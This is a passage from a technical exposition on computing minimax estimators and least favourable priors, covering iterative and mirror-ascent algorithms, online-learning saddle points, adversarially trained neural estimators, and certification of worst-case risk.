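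A curved estimate does better. For m = 1, the least favourable prior puts half its probability on −1 and half on 1. The Bayes estimate is then tanh(Y), an S-shaped function of Y that stays between −1 and 1. Its risk rises from 0.394 at θ = 0 to 0.450 at both ends of the interval, where the prior puts all its probability. The prior and the estimate therefore form a saddle point, and the minimax risk is 0.450.

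Such a simple formula exists only when m is small. For larger m the least favourable prior has more points, but always a finite number. This is because the Bayes estimate must have its highest risk at every point that carries probability, and its risk is an analytic function of θ. If an analytic function reaches its maximum at infinitely many points of a bounded interval, it is constant everywhere. The risk cannot be constant, because the estimate stays between −m and m, so its risk grows without limit as θ moves away from the interval. Computing the prior therefore means finding the number of points, their locations and their probabilities.

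### Why the search cannot get stuck

For a fixed estimate, the average risk is the sum of the risks in each state, weighted by the prior's probabilities, so it is linear in the prior. The Bayes risk is the minimum of these linear functions over all allowed estimates, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. A prior is therefore least favourable if no small change to it raises the Bayes risk, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. This holds even if the learner's problem is not convex.

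The coin game illustrates how to find a change in the prior that raises the Bayes risk. Under the even prior, the best rule is to follow the toss. Its average risk is 1/2 − q/4 when the biased coin has probability q. This line touches the Bayes risk at q = 1/2 and never falls below it elsewhere. Nature should move probability to the fair coin, where the current rule has higher risk.

In general, let d be the Bayes rule for a prior π on the states θ₁, θ₂ and so on. For any other prior π′,

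Bayes risk of π′ ≤ Bayes risk of π + Σ (π′ᵢ − πᵢ) R(θᵢ, d).

The right-hand side is the average risk of d under π′, and the best rule for π′ does at least as well. A list of slopes that bounds a concave function from above in this way is called a *supergradient*. Here the slopes are the risks of the current Bayes rule, so the search doesn't need to compute how the Bayes rule changes with the prior.

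### From Nelson's iteration to mirror ascent

The statistician Wayne Nelson published an iterative method for minimax problems in 1966, and Kempthorne followed in 1987 with a numerical method for finding the points of a least favourable prior and their probabilities. Chang and Davisson (1990), in *Two Iterative Algorithms for Finding Minimax Solutions*, credited Nelson with proving that a suitable sequence of priors converges, but noted that he had not shown how to construct it. Their own version works on a finite set of states:

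1. Choose any prior on the set and compute its Bayes rule.
2. Find the states where that rule has its highest risk. If this risk equals the Bayes risk, the prior is least favourable for the set, and the search stops.
3. Otherwise, spread some probability evenly over those worst states and mix it with the old prior, in the proportion that gives the largest Bayes risk. Then return to step 2 with the new Bayes rule.

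If the true states form a continuum, an outer loop searches the whole range for states where the risk is high, adds them to the set and starts again. It stops when the worst-case risk exceeds the Bayes risk by less than a chosen tolerance. Chang and Davisson also gave a variant that saves memory by replacing the least probable states, but it can fail if the set is too small. When the problem is to estimate a coin's chance of heads from a single toss, the variant fails with two states and works with three.

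Montiel Olea and Zubova used a different search, *stochastic mirror ascent*, and proved how far its answer can be from the optimum after a stated number of rounds. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Place I equally spaced points on the interval from −m to m and give each a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their total to get a prior.
3. Compute the Bayes rule for this prior. Under squared error it is the average of the grid points, each weighted by its probability given the observation: d(y) = Σ θᵢπᵢφ(y − θᵢ) / Σ πᵢφ(y − θᵢ), where φ is the standard normal density.
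4. For each grid point, simulate one observation with that mean and record the squared error of the Bayes rule.
5. Multiply the weight of each point by e raised to the power η times its squared error, where η is a small fixed step size.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been J rounds, then output the average of the J priors.

A single squared error is a very noisy but unbiased estimate of the risk at a point, and the noise largely cancels over thousands of rounds. With m = 1 and the step size given below, no round changes a weight by more than 1.3%, but the changes accumulate. If the risk at one point stayed 0.05 above the risk at another for the whole run, the ratio of the first point's weight to the second's would typically grow about 20,000-fold.

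Because the update multiplies the weights, they all stay positive, and the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Doubling a grid of 141 points adds about 14% to the number of rounds, although each round also takes longer. The last step uses the average prior because the Bayes risk is concave in the prior, so the Bayes risk of the average prior is at least the average of the J Bayes risks.

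### How far the prior can be from the optimum

Restricting Nature to a grid can only lower the largest Bayes risk, and Montiel Olea and Zubova proved that it does so by at most (3m³ + 4m²)/(I − 1). Stopping after J rounds costs at most a further ln(I)/(ηJ) + 8ηm⁴, apart from simulation noise. To keep each of these two errors at or below ε/2, they set

- I = 1 + (3m³ + 4m²)/(ε/2),
- J = 32m⁴ ln(I)/(ε/2)²,
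- η = (ε/2)/(16m⁴),

with I and J rounded up. For m = 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives 141 grid points, 63,345 rounds and a step size of 0.003125. The grid and the early stop then cost at most 0.05 each.

Simulation noise adds a third term. With probability at least 1 − α over runs of the algorithm, the Bayes risk of the final prior is below the minimax risk by at most

ε(1 + √(ln(1/α)/ln I)).

At 95% confidence this is 0.178 for m = 1. Since the minimax risk is 0.450, the theorem guarantees a Bayes risk of at least 0.272. This guarantee is weak because the uniform prior the algorithm starts with already has a Bayes risk of up to 0.253. The proof uses little beyond concavity and a bounded slope, so its bound must also hold for much harder functions. In practice the algorithm does far better, which a user can confirm by computing the Bayes risk of the final prior.

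The guarantee for the prior holds after finitely many rounds, but Montiel Olea and Zubova's other three theorems hold only in the limit as ε shrinks to zero. In that limit:

- the prior converges to the true least favourable prior, which is unique in this problem;
- the worst-case risk of its Bayes rule converges to the minimax risk;
- the Bayes rule converges to the minimax rule, uniformly over any bounded range of observations.

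None of these limits the worst-case risk of the estimate at a particular ε, so the user has to bound that risk separately.

### Turning risks on a grid into a certificate

A computer can calculate an estimate's risk at each grid point, but the risk may be higher in between. Montiel Olea and Zubova limited how much higher by proving that, for any estimate d with values between −m and m,

|R(θ, d) − R(θ′, d)| ≤ (3m² + 4m) |θ − θ′|.

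The proof starts from the expanded form of the risk, E[d²] − 2θE[d] + θ². Moving θ by a small amount h shifts the distribution of Y, which changes the probability of any event by at most h/2 and the risk by at most 3m²h. It also moves the target, which changes the risk by at most 4mh. The risk therefore has a *Lipschitz constant* of 3m² + 4m, which limits how steeply it can rise or fall. This limit holds whether the estimate comes from a formula, a lookup table or a neural network whose output is clipped to the interval.

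For any θ between two neighbouring grid points, applying the inequality from each side and averaging gives

R(θ, d) ≤ average of the two neighbouring risks + (3m² + 4m) × spacing/2.

The largest value of the right-hand side over all neighbouring pairs is a certificate for d. For m = 1 and 141 points, the spacing is 1/70 and the added term is 7/140, or 0.05. The certificate exceeds the true worst-case risk by at most 0.05, because the worst-case risk is at least the average of the risks at any two neighbouring points.

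An added term of 0.05 is large in this problem. On the 141-point grid, even the exact minimax estimate, tanh(Y), would have a certified bound just under 0.50, and the worst-case risk of Y/2 is exactly 0.50. The grid is fine enough for the search but too coarse to show that the result is clearly better than Y/2. Montiel Olea and Zubova therefore evaluated the finished estimate on 200,000 points, which reduces the added term to 0.000035 for m = 1. This is practical because the evaluation happens only once and the problem has one dimension.

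However, they estimated the risk at each point from 1,000 simulated observations, and a simulated average can fall below the true risk. For m = 1 the squared errors lie between 0 and 4, so Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, gives a margin of 0.155 at a single grid point with 95% confidence. The actual error is probably much smaller, but their published upper bound is strictly an estimate. This is easy to fix in one dimension, because each risk is an integral over a single variable and numerical integration can compute it with a proved error bound.

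The lower bound needs no correction for the grid, because a prior on the grid points is also a prior on the whole interval. The exact minimax risk is known for m up to 1, and it fell between Montiel Olea and Zubova's upper and lower bounds in every such case they tried.

### Gains and running times

The worst-case risk of the best linear estimate is at most 25% above the minimax risk, so no other estimate can have a worst-case risk more than 20% lower. For m between 1 and 4, Montiel Olea and Zubova's estimates lowered the worst-case risk by about 6% to 18%, with the largest reduction at m = 1.6. They set ε to a fifth of the best linear estimate's worst-case risk, and the amount of computation grew quickly with m.

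| m | ε | Grid points | Rounds | Time on a personal computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 141 | 63,345 | about 3 seconds |
| 1.6 | 0.14 | 315 | about 233,000 | about 45 seconds |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1,301 | about 2.3 million | about 2 hours |

With a limit of 15 minutes, the gain at m = 3 fell from about 14% to almost 6%. With five minutes, the method showed no gain beyond about m = 3. The prescribed number of rounds is probably higher than necessary, because the formula allows for squared errors as large as 4m² and those in the simulations were smaller. Using the observed sizes would cut the number of rounds by factors of about 2 at m = 1 and 5 at m = 2, but the guarantee does not yet cover step sizes chosen this way.

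Values of m around 1.6 occur in practice. Economists have two common ways to estimate how a change such as a rise in interest rates affects industrial output over time. *Local projections* give noisy estimates with little bias, while *vector autoregressions* give steadier ones that may be biased. The standardised difference between the two estimates is roughly normal, and its mean is the standardised bias. If the bias has a known limit, finding the best correction is a bounded normal mean problem. Montiel Olea and Zubova applied this to four published studies, with m between 1.52 and 1.64, and each calculation took less than a minute. They assumed that the vector autoregression had only slight errors, which should have favoured it, but the corrected estimates were very close to the local projections.

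### Low regret gives an approximate saddle point

Nelson's and Kempthorne's methods for locating the points of a prior apply only when there is one unknown parameter. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* presents an algorithm for any number of unknown parameters, in which the two players repeat the statistical game many times.

In each round, Nature chooses a prior and the learner replies with a Bayes estimate for it. Nature's *regret* is the extra risk it would have collected in total by choosing the single best state, in hindsight, for every round. (Earlier, "regret" meant a procedure's shortfall from the best one for the true state, which is a different quantity.) Suppose that after T rounds Nature's regret is at most ρ per round. Two inequalities then bound the minimax risk from both sides:

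- If the learner picks one of the T estimates at random, the worst-case risk is at most ρ above the average Bayes risk of the T priors. This follows from the definition of regret.
- The average Bayes risk of the T priors is at most the Bayes risk of their average. This follows from concavity.

The worst-case risk of the random choice therefore exceeds the Bayes risk of the average prior by at most ρ, and the minimax risk lies between the two. If ρ shrinks to zero as the rounds continue, these bounds converge to the same value, which gives a constructive proof of a minimax theorem.

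In the coin game, Nature's prior probability for the biased coin would fluctuate around 2/5. Just above that value the Bayes reply is to follow the toss, and just below it the reply is to answer "fair" whatever the toss. If the learner follows the toss in four rounds out of five, the average risk is 2/5 for both coins. Choosing a round at random and using its reply then gives the randomised minimax rule found earlier, although each reply is a fixed rule.

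The same argument gives a guarantee for mirror ascent after a finite number of rounds, whereas the theorem about the Bayes rule for the average prior holds only in the limit. For m = 1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring simulation noise, the regret per round is at most 0.05. The average of the 63,345 Bayes rules therefore has a worst-case risk at most 0.05 above the minimax risk on the grid, and at most 0.10 above it on the whole interval.

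### The two subroutines

For Nature to have low regret, its choices must be random, because the risk need not be a concave function of the state. The algorithm uses a method called *follow the perturbed leader*. Nature adds up the risks of all the earlier estimates in each state, adds a random bonus that varies linearly with the parameters, and moves to the state with the highest total. The distribution of this state is Nature's prior for the round. The learner then replies to that prior. (If both players waited to reply to each other, the game would never start.)

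The algorithm needs two subroutines:

- **A Bayes subroutine.** For any prior, it returns an estimate whose average risk is within α′ of the Bayes risk.
- **A worst-state subroutine.** For any collection of estimates and any bonus, it returns a state whose total is within α + βs of the maximum, where s measures the size of the bonus.

The theorem also assumes that the set of states is compact and that the risk has a Lipschitz constant L. With d parameters and a suitable amount of randomness, the worst-case risk after T rounds exceeds the minimax risk by at most a constant times

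d^(3/2) L/√T + α + α′ + β d^(3/2) L√T.

The Bayes risk of the average prior is below the minimax risk by at most an amount of the same order. Halving the first term takes four times as many rounds. The last term grows with the number of rounds, so a longer run also needs a more accurate worst-state subroutine. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so unlike Montiel Olea and Zubova's bound, it provides no numerical margin before the run, and the user has to measure the gap between the two bounds afterwards.

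Finding a worst state can take exponential time, because the total risk may have many local peaks, and finding a Bayes estimate can also require a great deal of computation. Symmetry sometimes removes both difficulties. Suppose the unknown mean is a vector of d numbers with length at most B, and each coordinate of the observation has independent normal noise of variance 1. Rotating the problem leaves it unchanged, so the risk of a suitable estimate depends only on the length of the mean. The worst-state subroutine then searches only the interval from 0 to B, whatever the value of d, and the Bayes estimate has an explicit formula. The paper proves that the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time for this problem.

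### What the experiments found

When there is one parameter, this is the bounded normal mean problem again, with B in place of m. Squared error is convex, so the learner can average the estimates instead of picking one at random. The table compares the result with the best linear estimate and an earlier lower bound on the minimax risk.

| m | Worst-case risk of the best linear estimate | Worst-case risk of the averaged estimate | Lower bound on the minimax risk |
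|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.449 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.688 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.799 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.869 | 0.814 |

The averaged estimate's simulated worst-case risk is within about 7% of the lower bound in every case. The simulations use a grid with a spacing of 0.05m, so these risks are not certificates. For m = 1, the simulated worst-case risk is 0.456, but even if the simulated risks were exact, Montiel Olea and Zubova's Lipschitz constant would give a certified upper bound of about 0.63.

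With ten parameters and B = 1.5√10 (about 4.7), the averaged estimate after 500 rounds had a worst-case risk of 6.80. The raw observation has a risk of 10, and the James–Stein estimate, which shrinks the observation towards zero, has a worst-case risk of 7.93. The Bayes estimate for a uniform prior on the sphere of radius B is minimax when B is below about 1.15√d, but here its worst-case risk was 11.75, higher than that of the raw observation. A prior that is least favourable for one uncertainty set can therefore give a very poor estimate for a slightly larger one.

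The measured gaps may not be reliable. With 30 parameters and B = 1.5√30, the averaged estimate had a reported worst-case risk of 20.57 and a gap of 0.0087, which implies that no estimate can have a worst-case risk below 20.56. Yet the Bayes estimate for the average prior, from the same run, had a reported worst-case risk of 20.30. This contradicts weak duality, so the numerical errors must be much larger than the gap. The risks came from 10,000 simulated observations per state and a grid with only about 20 steps, and either could have caused the errors.

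In linear regression, the gain depended on the amount of data. With five coefficients, about 1.5 observations per coefficient and a tight limit on the size of the coefficients, the averaged estimate had a worst-case risk of 0.583, compared with 0.664 for ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks the coefficients. With 20 coefficients, 40 observations and a looser limit, both methods had a worst-case risk of about 0.96, and the measured gap of 0.12 did not rule out a better estimate.

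The paper also estimates a covariance matrix and the entropy of a distribution, two problems without convenient formulas. For these, it uses small neural networks in place of the exact Bayes estimates and a general-purpose search to look for the worst state. Neither method has a bound on its error, so the reported worst-case risks may be too low.

For non-convex losses, the algorithm's output remains a random choice among T rules. Even with both subroutines, finding the best deterministic rule can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

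## Training neural networks to play both sides of the game

The methods in the previous section compute an exact or approximate Bayes rule for every new prior, which can be very slow when there are many unknown parameters. Luedtke, Carone and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to learn from data*, avoided this step by training two neural networks against each other. One network plays the statistician, taking a whole dataset as input and returning an estimate. The other plays Nature, generating states in which the first network currently has a high risk. They called the method *adversarial Monte Carlo meta-learning*. They took inspiration from AlphaGo Zero, a program that became the world's leading Go player by playing millions of games against itself.

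### Three training schemes

In the bounded normal mean problem, the statistician's network turns the observation Y into an estimate of θ. Nature's network turns random noise into a value of θ, so running it many times on fresh noise gives draws from a prior, and changing its weights changes the prior. Luedtke and colleagues described three ways to train:

- **Nested minimax.** Search for a state where the current estimate has a high risk, simulate data from that state, and adjust the statistician's weights to reduce the loss there. Then search again.
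- **Nested maximin.** Keep adding the current Bayes rule's worst state to the prior, as in Nelson's method.
- **Alternating.** Draw a state from Nature's network and a dataset from that state. Adjust the statistician's weights to lower the loss, then adjust Nature's weights to raise it.

They ruled out nested maximin because it takes too much computation. In one simple example, the number of points in the least favourable prior grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They mostly used the alternating scheme, which needs neither a full search nor a Bayes rule. When estimating a mean or a standard deviation, they updated the statistician's network ten times for each update to Nature's.

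A typical failure of alternating training is that Nature's network collapses onto a single state. The statistician's network then learns a rule that suits only that state, such as always answering "fair" in the coin game. Luedtke and colleagues added a penalty for when the current prior is easier for the statistician than the starting prior, because a least favourable prior should never be the easier of the two. The penalty worked in many problems but not all.

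They also proved a guarantee for nested minimax training, assuming that the risk is a convex function of the procedure and that the statistician may use almost any procedure. With suitable step sizes, the best procedure from K rounds has an expected worst-case risk that exceeds the minimax risk by at most a term of order (log K)/√K plus a term for errors in the search for the maximum risk. If every search stops 0.05 short of the true maximum, the second term stays at 0.05 however long training continues. The theorem doesn't cover a network of fixed size, because its risk is generally not convex in its weights.

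### Looking for the worst state after training

Once training ends, the estimate is fixed and the remaining task is the inner maximisation, finding the state with the highest risk, which is NP-hard in general. Luedtke and colleagues call this search *interrogation*. They used quick searches during training to choose which version of the network to keep, then searched that version more thoroughly to get the worst-case risk they reported. With one or two unknown parameters, they usually evaluated the risk on a grid. With more, they started searches from many random points or trained a new Nature network against the fixed estimate.

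For a single observation of a normal mean known to lie in [-m, m], the highest risk they found was within 5% of the minimax risk for a range of values of m. This is their most secure result, because the minimax risk was already known and the grid points were only 0.0001 apart, but it is not a certified bound. At m = 1, a 5% excess would mean a risk of 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the best linear estimate. If the network's output is clipped to the interval, Montiel Olea and Zubova's Lipschitz bound adds only 0.00035 for the gaps in the grid, but simulation noise adds much more. With 50,000 simulated observations at each of 20,001 grid points, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of about 0.045 to cover every point with 95% confidence. The certified risk would then be about 0.52, which is no better than the linear estimate's. Exact integration would remove most of this margin.

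### Where the trained networks did better and worse

The table shows the highest risk found for each method in five problems with more data or more parameters.

| Problem | Trained network | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a normal distribution, 50 observations | 0.313 | 0.320 (maximum likelihood) |
| Standard deviation of the same distribution | 0.086 | 0.112 (maximum likelihood) |
| Regression coefficient, predictors with correlation 0.994 | 8.9 | 11.6 (least squares) |
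| Regression coefficient, predictors with correlation 0.9 | 0.184 | 0.171 (least squares) |
| Sorting 10 observations into two clusters, share misplaced | 0.37 | 0.39 (expectation–maximisation) |

*Maximum likelihood* picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. In the first two problems, the mean lies between −5 and 5 and the standard deviation between 1 and 4. The network had to learn from training that only the sample's average and spread matter. In the regressions, the two coefficients form a vector of length at most 10. When two predictors are almost identical, the data give little information about their separate effects, so the limit on the coefficients is valuable, and the network used it well. The less similar predictors were the engine size and number of cylinders of 32 cars. With these, there was little room to improve on least squares, and the network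 did 8% worse, so training had not reached the minimax estimate.

Luedtke and colleagues also tried a problem where maximum likelihood is known to fail. As the sample grew from 10 to 160 observations, the worst-case risk of maximum likelihood rose from about 1.5 to over 3.5, while the trained networks' worst-case risk fell.

The network was less successful at constructing confidence regions, which were meant to contain both the mean and the standard deviation at least 95% of the time. At a middle setting of the trade-off between coverage and size, its regions met this target at 70% of the grid points, and the lowest coverage found was 90%. A conventional region had 95% coverage throughout and was smaller in the worst case.

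The hardest task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome from 50 examples, using 12 different models of how the outcome depends on the predictors. The risk was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Alternating training failed because Nature's network kept collapsing despite the penalty, so Luedtke and colleagues used nested minimax, which took about a week. The trained procedures had a lower reported worst-case risk than maximum likelihood in ten of the models. Maximum likelihood did better in the other two, where the true relationship was a small neural network with one or two hidden layers.

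These comparisons are hard to interpret because the searches were unequal. The search was run 300 times for each trained procedure but only three times for maximum likelihood, which was far slower to evaluate. In the two neural-network models, maximum likelihood was also checked at the trained procedure's worst state. A shorter search is more likely to miss a high risk, which favours maximum likelihood and could explain its two wins. The trained procedures' ten wins are more persuasive, but they aren't proved either. Proving that a procedure has the lower worst-case risk requires an upper bound on that risk, and a search gives only a lower bound.

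A search could also easily miss the worst state in the larger of the two neural-network models. That model has 25 parameters, each confined to an interval, so the set of states is a box with over 33 million corners. In each round of training, the search tried 250 states, 50 of which were corners.

### Why the gap looks smaller than it is

By weak duality, the average risk r(π, δ) lies between the Bayes risk of the prior π, which is a lower bound on the minimax risk, and the worst-case risk of the procedure δ, which is an upper bound. But training and search can directly measure only the average risk, which may be above or below the minimax risk.

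A search for the worst state returns some state, or some prior π′, with risk r(π′, δ). If the search has missed the worst state, this is below the worst-case risk of δ, so the supposed upper bound is too low. On Nature's side, a network δ′ trained against π has average risk r(π, δ′). If training is imperfect, this is above the Bayes risk, so the supposed lower bound is too high. Both errors reduce the apparent duality gap, which can be zero even when the two networks are far from a saddle point.

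For example, in the bounded normal mean problem with m = 1, suppose the statistician's network can represent only estimates of the form cY, and Nature's prior puts probability one half on each of −1 and 1. The best reply of this form is Y/2, with an average risk of 0.5. The risk of Y/2 is highest at −1 and 1, so Nature cannot raise it by changing the prior. The measured upper and lower bounds are therefore both 0.5, and the gap appears to be zero. The upper bound is correct for Y/2, but the lower bound is false because tanh(Y), which the network cannot represent, has a worst-case risk of 0.450. If the search for the worst-case mean had also been confined to values between −0.5 and 0.5, the reported worst-case risk of Y/2 would have been 0.31, which is lower than any estimate can achieve over the full range.

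The lower bound is easier to repair than the upper bound, which still needs a proof that covers every state. Any finite list of states drawn from Nature's network, with equal probability on each, is a legitimate prior. Under squared error, its Bayes estimate is a weighted average with an explicit formula, as in mirror ascent, and simulation can bound the estimate's average risk from below at a stated confidence level. The resulting bound may be loose, because a few widely separated states are easy to tell apart.

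### Learned estimates that use prior knowledge

A network of fixed size can generate only some priors, so alternating training seeks a Γ-minimax procedure, where Γ is the set of priors that Nature's network can produce. Luedtke, Chung and Sofrygin (2020) later chose Γ deliberately in *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures*, and used symmetry to make the search for a prediction procedure easier. For example, a prediction should not change when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit or when the observations are listed in a different order. They proved that if Γ and the class of procedures respect such symmetries, and some technical conditions hold, then restricting the statistician to symmetric procedures does not raise the smallest achievable worst-case risk over Γ. Building the symmetries into the network greatly improved the results for the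 same amount of computing.

*Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (Qiu and Luedtke, 2020) lets the user describe Γ by a few constraints, such as limits on the average of some quantity. The algorithm approximates the set of states by a finite grid and trains an estimate against the worst allowed prior on that grid. It then adds new states to the grid and repeats. It samples these states at random, favouring those that are consistent with the prior knowledge and have a high risk under the current estimate. When the estimate is a neural network, the theory guarantees only that training gets close to a local minimum of the worst-case risk on the grid.

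The method was tested on an old problem in ecology. The task was to predict, from a sample of 100 specimens, how many new species another 200 would contain. The simulated population had 188 species, and the expected number of new species was 48.

| Allowed average for the expected number of new species | Squared-error risk of the trained estimate |
|---|---|
| 45 to 50 | 22 |
| 40 to 55 | 56 |
| 35 to 60 | 76 |

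Two established estimates had risks of 146 and 265. The trained network took both as inputs and started from their average, so it only had to improve on them. Much of its advantage comes from the prior knowledge, which in the first row nearly determines the answer. In a second test, Qiu and Luedtke estimated entropy, a measure of diversity for which a good method already exists. The gains were modest, and with very weak prior knowledge the trained estimate was slightly worse in the simulated population.

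These are risks in one population, so they don't bound the worst case. Qiu and Luedtke also reported the trained estimate's average risk under the hardest prior they computed, which was 36, 85 and 108 for the three levels of prior knowledge. These figures are in the middle of the weak duality inequality, so they are neither upper bounds on the estimate's worst-case risk over Γ nor lower bounds on the risk other estimates could achieve.

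The largest of many noisy risk estimates tends to be too high, so Qiu and Luedtke recommend using one set of simulations to find the worst prior and a separate set to measure the risk under it. This removes the bias, but a worse prior may still exist. Their algorithm stops when new grid points no longer raise the worst-case risk by much. This doesn't guarantee an estimate close to the Γ-minimax one, as they point out, because the new points may have missed the difficult states.

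They also offer an alternative, *fictitious play*, in which each player replies to the average of the other's past choices. In every round, the risks of the two replies bracket the value of the game on the grid, and the bracket's width shrinks to zero. However, the bracket is valid only if both replies are exact. The statistician's exact reply is a Bayes rule, so a poorly trained network brings back the false lower bound.

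### A missed worst case in Go

Go is a good test of how much a search can miss, because its best programs have played far more training games than any opponent could. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They did not play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to win consistently without a computer's help.

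This attack solves the inner maximisation, just as training a new Nature network against a finished estimate does. KataGo's training was also a search for opponents that could beat it, but it missed a whole class of them. Adversarial training against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on positions that people had constructed to resemble the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Most of the reliable new attacks were again *cyclic*, in which the opponent captures a group of stones that forms a ring. So each defence mainly protected against particular versions of the attack. These tests date from June 2024 and do not cover programs released since.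 They show that a low error rate against every known attack is weak evidence of a low error rate against new ones.

The comparison with statistical estimates has limits. A fine grid can cover a problem with one or two parameters, but no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of possible Go games. The warning applies most to models with many parameters, such as the 25-parameter model above, and to image classifiers, whose inputs may have thousands of dimensions.

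### Transformers trained on many priors

Instead of using an adversary, more recent work trains one network on data from a very wide range of priors. In *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025) applied this approach to a problem that arises in sport, where a statistician estimates each hockey player's unknown scoring rate from one season's goals for every player. The rates come from an unknown prior, and each player's goals follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts. *Empirical Bayes* methods extract information about the prior from all the players' counts and use it to improve the estimate for each player.

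Teh and his co-authors trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on simulated sets of 512 counts. The priors came from two broad random families, with rates between 0 and 50. The researchers measured *regret*, here the extra squared error compared with a statistician who knows the prior. One test used a prior outside the training families, the least favourable prior on the interval from 0 to 50. The main comparison was with NPMLE, a classical method that first estimates the prior by maximum likelihood.

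| Number of counts | Lower regret on the least favourable prior |
|---|---|
| 128, 256 or 512 | both transformers |
| 1,024 | the 18-layer transformer, then NPMLE, then the 24-layer transformer |
| 2,048 | NPMLE |

The transformers were also about 100 times faster, and on real hockey and baseball data their predictions were about as good as NPMLE's or slightly better.

A transformer with low regret on the least favourable prior is not necessarily minimax, because its regret may be much higher on another prior. Teh and colleagues proved that, for any positive target, there is a transformer whose regret stays below that target for every prior on the interval, given enough counts. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a transformer.

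Their experiments also show why a statistician might not want the minimax estimate here. The minimax estimate for squared error, which is the Bayes rule for the least favourable prior, had an average regret of 14.7 on priors from one of the training families. This was hardly better than the 14.8 from using each raw count as the estimate. The minimax formula is fixed in advance, so it does not use the other players' counts. A simpler empirical Bayes method had an average regret of 5.6 with 512 counts, and the transformers had lower regret still.

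*Universal priors* (2026) develops a theory of why training on one distribution over priors can work for many test priors. In its experiments, transformers, including one trained on a deliberately simple distribution, again beat NPMLE at the length used in training. The results are averages over 4,096 runs, and the paper presents them as a proof of concept.

### Bayesian neural networks with a proved worst-case risk

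Mathematical analysis can sometimes replace the search for a worst state. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The task is to estimate p unknown means from one observation of each, with normal errors of variance 1, and the loss is the total squared error. Using the raw observations as the estimates gives a risk of p whatever the means are, and this is the minimax risk. The network's p outputs represent the means, so the distribution over the weights produces a prior on the means, and the estimator is the Bayes rule for that prior.

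Coulson and Wells proved that this estimate is not minimax when the number of means, p, is at least three and the weights are normally distributed with fixed variance. The prior puts too little probability on large means, so the rule shrinks large observations too far towards zero. If it shrinks them by a fraction ψ, its risk exceeds p by the average of a quantity that is positive whenever ψ‖Y‖² is greater than 2p. For a network with d layers, ψ‖Y‖² grows at least as fast as ‖Y‖ to the power 2/d, so it eventually exceeds 2p. With more layers the problem begins at larger means, and extra width doesn't remove it. In simulations the excess risk was visible with five means, although numerical error probably caused some of it, and it was relatively much smaller with 50 or 100.

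The solution is to make the variance of the network's output random, with a distribution that allows very large values. Coulson and Wells proved that, with five or more means, a particular beta-prime distribution makes the estimate minimax. The estimate is also *admissible*, meaning no other estimate does at least as well for every set of means and better for some. The rule shrinks small observations strongly and large ones only slightly. With five means and ‖Y‖² = 100, it shrinks the observations by about 6%.

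This is a true certificate because, if the errors are normal with variance 1, the risk is at most p for every possible set of means. But it has little bearing on neural networks in general. The beta-prime distribution replaces everything that the network's depth and width contributed to the prior, so the final estimate is the same simple formula for every architecture. The proofs for both kinds of prior also rely on a special feature of this problem, which is that the fraction by which the rule shrinks the observations depends on the data only through the single number ‖Y‖².

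Coulson and Wells see a use for their result in *prior-fitted networks* such as TabPFN, which are transformers trained to imitate Bayesian prediction under a chosen prior. If the prior leads to a rule with a poor worst case, a network that imitates the rule perfectly will have one too. Even with a good prior, the proof applies to the exact Bayes rule, so certifying the trained transformer would also require a bound on how far its predictions can depart from that rule on any dataset.

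## Why the convexity assumption fails for network weights

Sion's theorem and the guarantee for nested minimax training both require convexity on the learner's side. Whether a neural network meets this requirement depends on what counts as the learner's choice.

### Weights, functions and mixtures

There are three ways to describe the choice, and each has its own way of blending two options:

- **Weights.** The learner chooses a list of numbers. A blend of two lists averages them weight by weight.
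- **Functions.** The learner chooses a rule that turns inputs into predictions. A blend averages the two predictions at every input.
- **Mixtures.** The learner chooses a probability distribution over functions. A blend runs one of two networks, picked at random.

The network f(x) = a₁·relu(b₁x) + a₂·relu(b₂x), where relu(t) = max(t, 0), computes f(x) = x when its weights (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) are (1, 1, −1, −1). Swapping the two hidden units gives the weights (−1, −1, 1, 1), which compute the same function. The midpoint of the two weight vectors is (0, 0, 0, 0), which computes 0 for every input. If the correct answer is always y = x, the expected squared loss is 0 at both ends and E[x²] at the midpoint.

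A convex loss could not rise in the middle like this. The loss is not even quasi-convex, because the set of weights with zero loss contains both lists but not their midpoint. Larger networks have the same problem many times over, since a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings that compute the same function. (Fixing b₁ and b₂ and training only a₁ and a₂ would restore convexity, an approach that a later section applies to classifiers.)

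The other two kinds of blend, averaging the two functions and picking one of the two networks at random, both give x again. The functions that this network can compute also form a convex set, because each is one straight line through the origin for positive x and another for negative x, and the average of two such functions has the same form.

The set of functions that a network can compute is not convex even with a single hidden unit. The function a·relu(bx) is always zero on one side of the origin, but the average of relu(x) and relu(−x) is |x|/2, which is nonzero on both sides. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that the functions of a fixed-size network form a "highly non-convex" set for all activation functions except possibly a few exotic ones.

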